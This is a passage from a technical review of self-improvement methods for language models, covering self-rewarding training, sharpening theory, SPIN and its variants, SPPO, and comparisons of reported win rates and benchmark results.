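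Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, because models such as Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gap under almost no method of judging. But the size of the gap depends on the method. In one of their comparisons, Qwen-2 0.5B had a gap of 3.4 points when they scored answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", and less than one point when it wrote out its reasoning and a verdict. Garg and colleagues also found that small models judged far better through probabilities than through written scores. Some larger models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, instead had no gap when they judged by probability and a positive one when they reasoned first.

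Song and colleagues trained four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, over repeated rounds, each on its own filtered answers to GSM8K. The gap was close to zero after two or three rounds, regardless of model size. With probability-based judging, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap disappeared after one round. The models' answers also became less varied, which may be one reason the gap closed.

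Some of the measured improvement came from formatting rather than judging. After the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were more accurate than the gap could explain because they had learned to put the final answer in the format the test required. A developer who looks only at the benchmark score before and after training would count this as self-improvement.

Developers can measure the gap before training. They sample eight answers to each of 300 prompts, have the policy score them, and ask people to compare the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the other seven. If people prefer the highest-scoring answer only about half of the time, the scores contain nothing useful to train on. With 300 prompts the margin of error is just under six percentage points, so detecting a small gap takes more prompts. It also helps to check how often the highest-scoring answer is the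 longest, and to repeat the test before each round of training.

### Concentrating probability on answers the model already rates highly

Training can't add information that is in neither the model nor its data, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it can make existing information easier to reach. They use "sharpening" to mean any process that shifts a model towards answers that it scores highly itself.

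In their theory, the score is the log-probability of the whole answer under the starting model:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)=\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x).$$

They call this reward "stylized", meaning that it is deliberately simple. It requires no rubric and no judging prompt. A model that has been fully sharpened would always give its likeliest answer, $y^*(x)$. More precisely, a model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if it gives the starting model's likeliest answer a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts:

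$$\mathbb{P}_{x}\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

A model that picks the likeliest token at each step can still miss its likeliest answer, because the likeliest first token may not begin that answer. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40%. After "A" it has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each full answer has a probability of 6%. After "B" it continues in the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Picking the likeliest token at each step leads to an answer that starts with "A" and has a probability of only 6%. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the likeliest one can require an impractically long search. If the model is trained on the results of such a search, it doesn't have to repeat the search for every user.

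With this reward, the exact solution of reinforcement learning under a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\beta=1$ the exponent is 2, and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. With $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 11, and the first answer gets 99.6%. Accuracy then nearly doubles if the first answer is right, but drops from 30% to 0.4% if the second is right. Sharpening therefore helps only on prompts where the model's most probable answer is a good one.

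The model must also find its most likely answer before it can learn from it. Huang and colleagues measure this difficulty with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)$. If the most likely answer has a probability of 5% on every prompt, the coefficient is 20, and it takes about 20 samples on average to see that answer once. The self-rewarding loop uses four samples, which would include that answer only 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed by any method that learns only from such samples grows in proportion to this coefficient.

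In experiments, the researchers drew up to 50 answers to each question and kept the most likely one. This always beat sampling one answer at random, and often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. Fine-tuning on the selected answers then raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, by 19% in relative terms on the MATH benchmark and by 2% on GSM8K. These gains are probably near the most one can expect, since the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

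Selecting by probability sometimes made the answers worse. Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so the method can favour short answers that skip useful reasoning. The self-rewarding loop had the opposite problem, and its answers more than doubled in length. The loop's rubric scores also count as a self-reward under Huang and colleagues' general definition, but their theorems are about log-probabilities, and training on the two rewards can change a model in different ways.

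### Guarantees for repeated self-rewarding

Huang and colleagues analysed a single stage of training from a fixed starting model. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extended the analysis to repeated rounds, in which the model from each round supplies the reward for the next. They used the same kind of reward, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, their main bound is

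$$\mathbb{P}_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad B_T=\sqrt{1/c}+\sqrt{\kappa_0\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{1-T}}.$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model is not yet confident in its own likeliest answer, $y_T^*(x)$. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. On the right, $\kappa_0$ is the starting model's coverage coefficient, which is large for a model that spreads its probability thinly. The result rests on these assumptions:

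- The kind of model being trained can represent the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.
- The penalty strength $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$.
- The model's likeliest answer never has a probability below some positive number $c$, on any prompt or in any round.
- That answer always leads the runner-up by a margin of at least $\gamma$ in log-probability.

The second term of $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude from this that self-rewarding works because repetition removes the influence of a poor starting model. They also prove that in the worst case a single round must fail on a share of prompts that grows with $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, so a model that starts very uncertain can't reliably become confident in one round.

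But the paper's definitions make the reduction in the bound much smaller than "exponential" suggests. The minimum probability $c$ covers every round, including the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that doesn't, and even an unlimited number of rounds can at most halve the bound. With $c=0.01$, $\kappa_0=50$ and $n=10{,}000$, $B_T$ is 17.1 after one round, 12.1 after two and 10.6 after three, and it can't fall below 10.

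For long answers, the bound is too loose to be useful. If a model's most likely answer has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The factor $1/\sqrt{nc}$ then stays above 1 until $n$ reaches about 1.4 billion pairs, whereas Yuan and colleagues used a few thousand.

The bound applies to the model's confidence, not the quality of its answers. Fu and colleagues describe their result as a safeguard against model collapse, but a model could satisfy the bound perfectly while giving the same wrong answer to a prompt every time. A developer therefore still needs an outside evaluation to decide whether another round of training will help.

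### The policy as a yes-or-no classifier

Garg and colleagues later changed how the policy scores its answers. They had it write four answers to each prompt, ranked the answers by the probability it assigned to "Yes", and ran DPO on the highest and lowest. They report that the resulting models performed about as well as models trained on labels from leading reward models. The experiment used only one round on a fixed set of pairs, so it doesn't show whether the scores would stay reliable over repeated rounds.

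Their tests of labellers also suggest that specialised training can make a model a worse judge. Models tuned for mathematics were worse at judging answers than their general-purpose counterparts, perhaps because they had learned to write long reasoning and no longer followed an instruction to answer yes or no. The best model tuned for code, however, judged as well as a dedicated reward model.

Garg and colleagues criticise the original self-rewarding loop for training the model to answer but not to judge, which they say leaves its judgement unchanged. Llama 2 70B's judging accuracy did rise slightly in each round, but the gains were too small to confirm or refute this claim. Methods such as meta-rewarding also train the model to judge.

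### Scoring each step in mathematics

Whole-answer scores work poorly in mathematics, where a single wrong step can invalidate a long solution. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o agreed with people 88% of the time when it compared two candidates for the next step in a solution, but only 32% of the time when it scored whole solutions.

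The loop therefore works on single steps. The model writes six candidates for the next step, compares each with the others, and counts the wins. The candidate with the most wins becomes part of the solution and forms a preference pair with the candidate that has the fewest. If all six tie, the model goes back one step. DPO then trains the model on each pair, with the problem and the earlier steps as the prompt.

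Zhang and colleagues compared this with whole-answer self-rewarding on two Qwen2.5-Math models. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole answers | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, whole answers | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

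Judging single steps gave better results than judging whole answers in every round, but two small tests account for much of the difference. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, yet each counts for a sixth of the average. Between SFT and the third round, the 72-billion model solved three more problems on AIME and five more on AMC, which raised its scores by 10 and 12.5 points. Without those two tests, judging single steps raised the average by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one, while judging whole answers raised it by 0.9 and 0.2.

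The answers did not get longer the way they had with Llama 2 70B. On MATH, the 72-billion-parameter model went from 8.4 steps per solution to 5.5, but the average step became about 58% longer, so total length rose by only about 4%. Greater length is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, and it would matter less in a test that checks only the final answer.

During the loop, the models got better at solving problems but not at comparing steps. The initial SFT raised the smaller model's accuracy at comparing steps from 57.2% to 92.8%, and it then stayed between 91.6% and 92.2%. The larger model's accuracy stayed at around 95.5%. The gains in problem solving after SFT relied on judgement the models had acquired at the start.

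That judgement came from stronger outside sources. Zhang and colleagues made about 4,200 judging examples by training a 72-billion-parameter reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of labelled reasoning steps. They used the reward model to find good and bad steps, had OpenAI's o1 compare them, and kept the pairs where the two models agreed. The o1 model also split almost 29,000 worked solutions into steps for the SFT data. A developer with such a reward model could use it to label the policy's steps directly. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether self-judgement works better than this.

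## Self-play against reference answers

Unlike self-rewarding training, which needs a policy that can judge its own answers, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no judge. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model that has finished SFT and reuses the same SFT data in each round.

1. The policy writes a new answer to each SFT prompt.
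2. The answer in the SFT data (the reference answer) becomes the chosen one, and the policy's new answer becomes the rejected one.
3. Training on these pairs updates the policy, with a frozen copy from the start of the round as the reference model.
4. The updated policy starts the next round.

### The game behind the loss

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game with two players. The scorer tries to give reference answers higher scores than the policy's answers, and the writer tries to produce answers that score highly. Let $y$ be the reference answer, $y'$ the policy's answer, and $\pi_t$ the policy at the start of the round. The scorer $f$ minimizes

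$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

With the simpler loss $\ell(z)=-z$, the scorer could lower its loss without limit by widening the gap between its scores for the reference answers and the model's own answers. The logistic loss falls by less and less as that gap widens.

The writer maximizes its expected score minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$. As in DPO, this has an exact solution, $\pi\propto\pi_t\,e^{f/\beta}$. Chen and colleagues then allow only scorers of the form $f=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is a language model. If we put this $f$ into the writer's solution, $\pi_t$ cancels and leaves $\pi_\theta$. The model that defines the best scorer is therefore also the writer's best reply, and a single training run updates both players. The scorer's loss becomes

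$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Since $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with the reference answer as the winner. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, call the two losses identical, so a developer can run SPIN with ordinary DPO code. Chen and colleagues call the methods fundamentally different, because SPIN's derivation doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model and works with other decreasing convex losses. In practice, the methods differ in their data, because DPO needs someone to judge which answer is better and SPIN assumes the reference answer is.

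At the start of a round, the policy equals its frozen copy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2=0.693$. The update in the earlier DPO example, with $\beta=0.1$ and log-ratios of +2 and −3, would lower it to 0.474. In the next round, a new frozen copy replaces the old one, the policy generates a new answer, and the loss returns to 0.693. The loss therefore doesn't measure whether the policy has improved since the previous round.

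### Where training stops

The main theorem in Chen and colleagues' paper is that a round of training leaves the policy unchanged if it already matches the distribution of the reference answers. If it doesn't match, training will change it for some value of $\beta$.

This is because each pair of answers is equally likely to appear in either order when the two distributions match. An update that gives one order a gap of 0.5 gives the reverse order a gap of −0.5. The losses are 0.474 and 0.974, and their average of 0.724 is higher than the loss of 0.693 without the update.

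The theorem assumes a decreasing, convex loss and a model that can represent the reference distribution exactly. It also concerns the full distribution of answers, but a dataset usually has one answer per prompt, so a policy that matched the dataset exactly would only reproduce those answers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits how well the model can perform. SFT has the same target, so in theory SPIN can't do better than perfect SFT. Ordinary preference tuning can go past its examples. In one case, a model trained to prefer three bold headings to two ended up using 81. In SPIN, the next round would pair an answer with 81 headings with a reference answer containing three, and push the number back down.

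The theorem describes a stopping point but doesn't show that training gets there. If a round reaches the exact minimum of its loss, Chen and colleagues show that the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto \pi_t\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the reference distribution. Suppose the reference answers to a question are "yes" half of the time and the policy says "yes" 40% of the time. With $\beta=1$, one round brings the policy to 50%. With $\beta=5$, it reaches 42%. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used in all but their last round, it jumps to 97.5%, and the round after that would take it to almost zero. Each exact round multiplies the remaining error in the log-odds by $1-1/\beta$, so the rounds converge only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. Training at 0.1 presumably works because a short run stops long before the minimum. A developer who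 trains each round for longer at a low $\beta$ may therefore get oscillation, and the paper itself recommends a larger $\beta$ as the policy nears its target.

### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

The experiment started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral 7B already supervised fine-tuned on about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. Chen and colleagues took 50,000 of the prompts and ran four rounds. From the second round on, they added the previous round's pairs to the new ones. The run took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, with most of that time spent on training rather than generation.

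The leaderboard average in the table covers six tests, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. MT-Bench is a set of questions, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of ten.

| | Leaderboard average | Gain | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.14 | | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
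| Round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | not reported |
| DPO on GPT-4's labels | 61.31 | | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | not reported |

Another epoch of SFT on the same data lowered the average to 57.23, so the gain didn't come from training for longer. More epochs within the first round didn't match the second round, which suggests generating new answers helped. But GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for 78% of the total gain, and two of the other four tests fell slightly.

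Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached its limit. That may be true, but they cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. Both changes make the policy move less, so the small final gain is weak evidence of such a limit.

The DPO model started from the same checkpoint and learned from about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs. SPIN outscored it in the second round without any new data. Running DPO on those pairs after SPIN raised the average further, to 64.05, so the gains from the two methods at least partly add up.

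On MT-Bench, by contrast, SPIN's best score is 6.78, barely above Zephyr's published score after SFT (6.64) and well below its score after DPO (7.34), both quoted by Shen and colleagues. SPIN's score is this low because the SFT model that Chen and colleagues measured scored only 5.94. Some of SPIN's apparent gain may just make up for that poor starting point.

Shen and colleagues also ran a single round of SPIN, starting from the pretrained Mistral 7B and using 50,000 samples. It scored 7.04 on MT-Bench, against 6.77 for their own SFT model and 7.60 for SFT followed by DPO. SPIN improved on the SFT model by about a third as much as DPO did. MT-Bench probably overstates DPO's gain, since GPT-4 grades the test and also labelled the DPO pairs. Shen and colleagues treat a difference of 0.11 on this test as noise, and the gains in the second and third rounds of the original experiment were only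 0.19 and 0.13.

### Who wrote the reference answers

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the UltraChat dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so GPT-3.5 wrote the preferred response in every pair. They nevertheless describe SPIN as using human-annotated data and needing no feedback from a stronger model.

In one example from the SPIN paper, the question is how most commuters travel in Southampton. The reference answer begins with a disclaimer about having no access to current data, which is how a chatbot talks. The SFT model had answered with percentages that looked made up. After one round of SPIN, it gave the disclaimer and left out the percentages. But on a similar question about the economy of Horsham, the model after three rounds gave the disclaimer and then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a named report. The model had clearly picked up the wording, but it is much less clear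 whether it had learned not to invent figures.

SPIN further improved the model using data that the developer already had, and no stronger model took part in the rounds. But the model was being trained to imitate GPT-3.5 for a second time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can improve this way without a stronger one. Testing that would require running SPIN on answers that people wrote.

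Reference answers from a better model would raise the limit on how much self-play can improve a model, but Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that plain supervised fine-tuning on those answers might then be enough.

### When the reference answer isn't better

SPIN labels every policy answer as worse than the reference answer, even when it is better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that on many prompts the reference answer is no better than the policy's, or is partly worse, and that training on such pairs is unstable.

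SPIN in effect labels every reference answer as the better one, so its label accuracy is the share of prompts on which people prefer the reference answer. By the earlier $2a-1$ rule, an accuracy of 80% gives 0.6 of the signal of perfect labels, and 55% gives 0.1. Each successful round lowers this accuracy because the policy gets closer to the reference answers, while the noise from each pair stays the same. A developer can measure the accuracy with a blind human comparison before every round.

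This is a bigger problem now than in 2024. A recent small model may already write better answers than GPT-3.5 did in 2023, and SPIN on UltraChat would then train it toward worse ones. The test by He and colleagues described earlier, in which an outside model's answer won every pair, is consistent with this, since the policy ended up slightly worse than its SFT starting point.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, describe two more faults. One occurs when the policy's answer is identical to the reference answer. The two log-ratios then cancel, so the loss is 0.693 for any policy and the pair provides no training signal.

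The loss also measures how far an answer's probability has moved, not how high it is. Suppose the reference answer goes from a log-probability of −60 to −58 and the policy's answer goes from −40 to −43. The loss falls to 0.474 as before, but the policy is still much more likely to write its own answer than the reference answer. Wang and colleagues found that this had happened on nearly half of the training pairs after the second round.

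They also reran SPIN for five rounds from the same checkpoint and averaged the scores on ten tests. The average started at 38.56 and was 40.07, 39.84, 41.14, 40.92 and 40.62 after the five rounds, peaking in the third. It fell only slightly between the third and fifth rounds, but individual scores changed more. The score on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions, rose from 14.5 to 22.9, while the score on MMLU fell from 57.7 to 53.6.

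### Variants that try to stabilize the rounds

Wang and colleagues' own method, T-SPIN, adds a third answer $y_0$ to each pair, written by the initial policy before any self-play. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_\theta(y')\big)+0.1\,\ell\big(\log\pi_\theta(y')-\log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\big].$$

The second term still provides a training signal when $y$ and $y'$ have become alike. The loss has no reference model, so it depends on how likely the answers are under the policy, not on how much their likelihoods have changed. But the second term relies on another unchecked assumption, that the policy's current answers are better than its first ones. If a round of training made the policy worse, this term would reinforce the worse behavior.

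T-SPIN's score rose in every round, reaching 43.47. Without the second term it reached 41.79, so both changes seem to help. But almost nine tenths of the gain over the starting model came from GSM8K and IFEval, and the starting model scored only 2.8% on IFEval, perhaps partly because of formatting. More SFT on the full UltraChat set also raised the GSM8K score by 16 points in this study, but lowered it slightly in Chen and colleagues' experiment with the same checkpoint and data. Neither paper explains this discrepancy, which makes small differences between the methods hard to trust.

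Li and colleagues trace the instability to unbounded rewards. They view SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation learning, a method from robotics in which a reward model learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the learner's. Their bound on the error after many rounds grows with the square of the largest possible reward, and SPIN's loss does not limit the reward. When they trained with SPIN, the size of the gradient (the update signal) started near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001.

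Their alternative, SPIF, gives each answer a fixed target. It pulls $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$ towards $+r$ for the reference answer and $-r$ for the policy's own, and penalizes the squared distance. An example with $r=0.5$, leaving out a smaller term that discourages large changes, shows the difference:

| | Reward, reference answer | Reward, policy's answer | SPIN loss | SPIF loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
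| Start of the round | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| Reference up, own answer down | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.474 | 0.065 |
| Both down | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.474 | 0.365 |

SPIN's loss is the same for the last two rows, while SPIF's rises when the reference answer becomes less likely. A wrong pair also does limited harm in SPIF, because it stops affecting training once the target is reached. But SPIF still treats every reference answer as the better one.

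Li and colleagues compared the methods on UltraChat, along with SPACE, another variant, which borrows a technique called noise-contrastive estimation. These are averages over four multiple-choice tests after three rounds:

| | Qwen3-4B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
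| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

Three rounds of SPIN did no better than plain SFT. Wang and colleagues also found no gain. In their tests, SFT on the same 50,000 examples scored 40.65 and SPIN finished at 40.62. Both groups were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune SPIN carefully, so these results aren't conclusive. Still, a developer considering self-play should run SFT as a baseline, and if SFT falls short, a bounded loss looks more promising than the original. None of these studies had people rate the answers.

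### Self-play with a labeller

Researchers also use "self-play" for methods in which a labeller compares the policy's answers with each other and picks the winners. These methods need no reference answers and belong with the labelled methods in earlier sections.

Some self-play methods start from a problem with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a single score. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, preferences can form cycles, which no such scores can reproduce. Suppose a labeller prefers a short answer to a detailed one, the detailed one to a friendly one, and the friendly one to the short one, each 70% of the time. If a policy always gives the same answer, one of the others beats it 70% of the time. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any opponent.

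Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy beats it more than half of the time. Munos and colleagues made it the goal of training in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Their algorithm, Nash-MD, has the policy compete against a blend of itself and the initial policy, which keeps it from drifting too far from the initial policy. They tested it on summarizing Reddit posts.

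Wu, Sun and colleagues give a simpler update in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), or SPPO. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the labeller compares them in pairs, and each answer gets an estimated win rate $\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)$ against the current policy. Training then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right],$$

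where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $\eta=5$, an answer that wins 80% of the time has a target of 1.5, so its probability should rise by a factor of 4.5. An answer that wins 20% of the time should fall to 22% of its old probability, and one that wins half of the time should stay where it is. SPIF's loss has the same form, with the labeller's win rates replaced by the assumption that the reference answer always wins.

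SPPO's main theoretical result is that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the Nash equilibrium, provided that the model can fit each round's update exactly. Developers deploy the last policy, which this result does not cover. In the example with the cycle, the policy could keep switching between short, friendly and detailed answers forever while its average stayed near a third of each. The guarantee for Nash-MD covers the last policy, but only for a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for every answer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence of the last policy in a more realistic setting. Its analysis also suggests that plain self-play updates can be unstable, and the paper offers a stabilized version.

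SPPO also uses the labeller's margins without correcting them. *S-SPPO* (2026) points out that these margins are uncalibrated. It adjusts them by how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning, presumably because a labeller can assign a large margin between two answers that mean nearly the same thing.

No reference answer limits a policy trained with SPPO, but the equilibrium is only the best policy by one labeller's preferences, biases included.

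## How the methods compare on helpfulness and harmlessness

Two research groups ran self-rewarding training on Mistral 7B and got different results. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) reports that the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.7% to 26.2% after three rounds. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2025) reports a win rate of 10.7% both before and after three rounds.

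Both groups used the same loop and nominally the same base model, so the difference probably comes from the rest of the set-up. They fine-tuned on different answers and used different examples to teach the model to judge. One group sampled seven answers per prompt and the other four, and they used different OpenAI models as the evaluator. A 15-point gap between two papers can therefore arise even when the method is the same.

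The number of labels varies even more across methods. The original self-rewarding experiment used about 11,000 pairs, SPIN used 50,000 prompts, and Constitutional AI used more than 318,000 comparisons. Evaluators also tend to favour long answers and models that learned from a model related to the evaluator. The fairest comparisons start every method from the same SFT model, use the same evaluator, and correct for answer length.

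### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval 2.0 reports two win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the share of prompts a model wins. The length-controlled win rate estimates what that share would be if the model's answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. It comes from a logistic regression that predicts the evaluator's choice from the model, the prompt's difficulty and the difference in length between the two answers, with that difference then set to zero. Lee and colleagues corrected their human ratings for length in much the same way.

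Suppose all prompts are equally difficult, and the fitted log-odds of a win are −1.2 plus a length term. If the model's long answers make the length term 0.4, the raw win rate is σ(−0.8), or 31%, and the length-controlled rate is σ(−1.2), or 23%. A model whose answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's has a negative length term, so the correction raises its score.

Zhou and colleagues also ran self-rewarding training on Mistral 7B Instruct, a version that its developer had already tuned for chat. The two win rates tell different stories:

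| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Average answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The model's raw win rate rose in every round. After the correction, its win rate rose three points in the first round and lost most of that gain in the next two, while its answers became 85% longer. With 805 prompts, each win rate in this range has a margin of error of two to three points, so even the first round's gain is uncertain.

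Length control can also remove real improvement, because some long answers win by covering something that a short one left out. It doesn't correct for other features that evaluators favor, such as bold headings. A developer should therefore look at the raw and length-controlled win rates along with the average length. If only the raw rate rises, the model has probably learned to write longer answers.

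### Three methods from the same starting model

Wang and colleagues compared SPIN, self-rewarding training, and DPO with preference labels from an outside model, starting each from the same version of Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison on Mistral 7B, but without SPIN.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for SFT | 5,000 from Open Assistant and UltraFeedback | 5,000 from Alpaca, plus the small LIMA dataset |
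| Judging examples for SFT | 1,871 | 2,000 |
| New prompts per round | 4,000 or 5,000 (the paper gives both) | 4,000 |
| Outside labeller | AutoJ, with 6 or 13 billion parameters | Skywork-Reward, with 8 billion parameters |
| Evaluator on AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |

These are the length-controlled win rates, in percent:

| Base model and source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
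|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SPIN | 8.7 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, self-rewarding | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoJ 6B | 8.7 | 16.3 | 18.2 | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoJ 13B | 8.7 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Mistral 7B, self-rewarding | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 | not run |
| Mistral 7B, own DPO log-ratio | 10.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 | not run |
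| Mistral 7B, Skywork-Reward | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | not run |

SPIN did worst, leaving Llama below its starting point in three of the four rounds and level with it in the last. Llama's average answer length went from 1,324 to 1,712, 1,150, 1,705 and then 1,404. This looks like the oscillation that SPIN's theory predicts at a low $\beta$, and Wang and colleagues used 0.1 throughout. They also gave SPIN less than a tenth as many prompts per round as the original SPIN experiments used, and didn't report its scores on GSM8K or TruthfulQA, where those experiments found its largest gains. The result is evidence against using SPIN to improve chat answers from a small dataset, but weaker evidence against its other uses.

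For Llama, preference labels from an outside model, AutoJ 13B, were hardly better than the model's own. After four rounds, the length-controlled win rates were 19.6% with AutoJ 13B's labels and 19.9% with Llama's own. Wang and colleagues conclude that AutoJ 13B gave significantly better results, which is true of the raw win rate (28.9% against 19.7%). But AutoJ 13B's raw rate is nine points above its length-controlled rate, probably because the answers had become very long. AutoJ 13B also led on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts (13.8 against 8.8), but that score is not corrected for length. On MT-Bench, it was slightly behind.

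The outside labels did better on Mistral. Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason when they tested the labellers on RewardBench. With ties left out, the self-rewarding Mistral picked the right answer only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Scoring answers by how far DPO had raised their probability worked better, and came within the margin of error of Skywork-Reward. Their own method, which trains only on pairs where both kinds of self-scoring agree and penalizes length, reached 24.9%. A model's own labels can therefore work better than an outside model's if the developer can identify which ones are reliable.

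The quality of the starting judge may also explain why self-rewarding training worked on Mistral in one study and failed in the other. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score the candidate judging examples and kept only those where its ranking matched the dataset's. This made the model a better judge at the start, but it also meant that GPT-4o, the evaluator, had helped select the labeller's training data. SPIN started from the same SFT model but never used that model's judgements, so the comparison may slightly favour self-rewarding training.

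Larger models also gained more from self-rewarding training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, four rounds raised the controlled win rate by 15.6 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 11.2 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for Llama 3.2 3B. The smallest model's result fits with the finding that small models often can't tell their good answers from their bad ones. The 8-billion model's scores on mathematics, science, coding and factual questions rose by between 0.7 and 2 points, whereas Llama 2 70B's scores on most academic tests had fallen in the original experiment.

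Neither study used human raters. Wang and colleagues ran SPIN and AutoJ only on Llama 3.1 8B, so their results can't show how the three methods rank on a larger model. They measured helpfulness and general skill but not harm.

### Constitutional AI in full

The most detailed evidence on harmlessness still comes from the 2022 experiments in Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues started with an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only for helpfulness, so it usually complied with harmful requests. Their largest models had 52 billion parameters.

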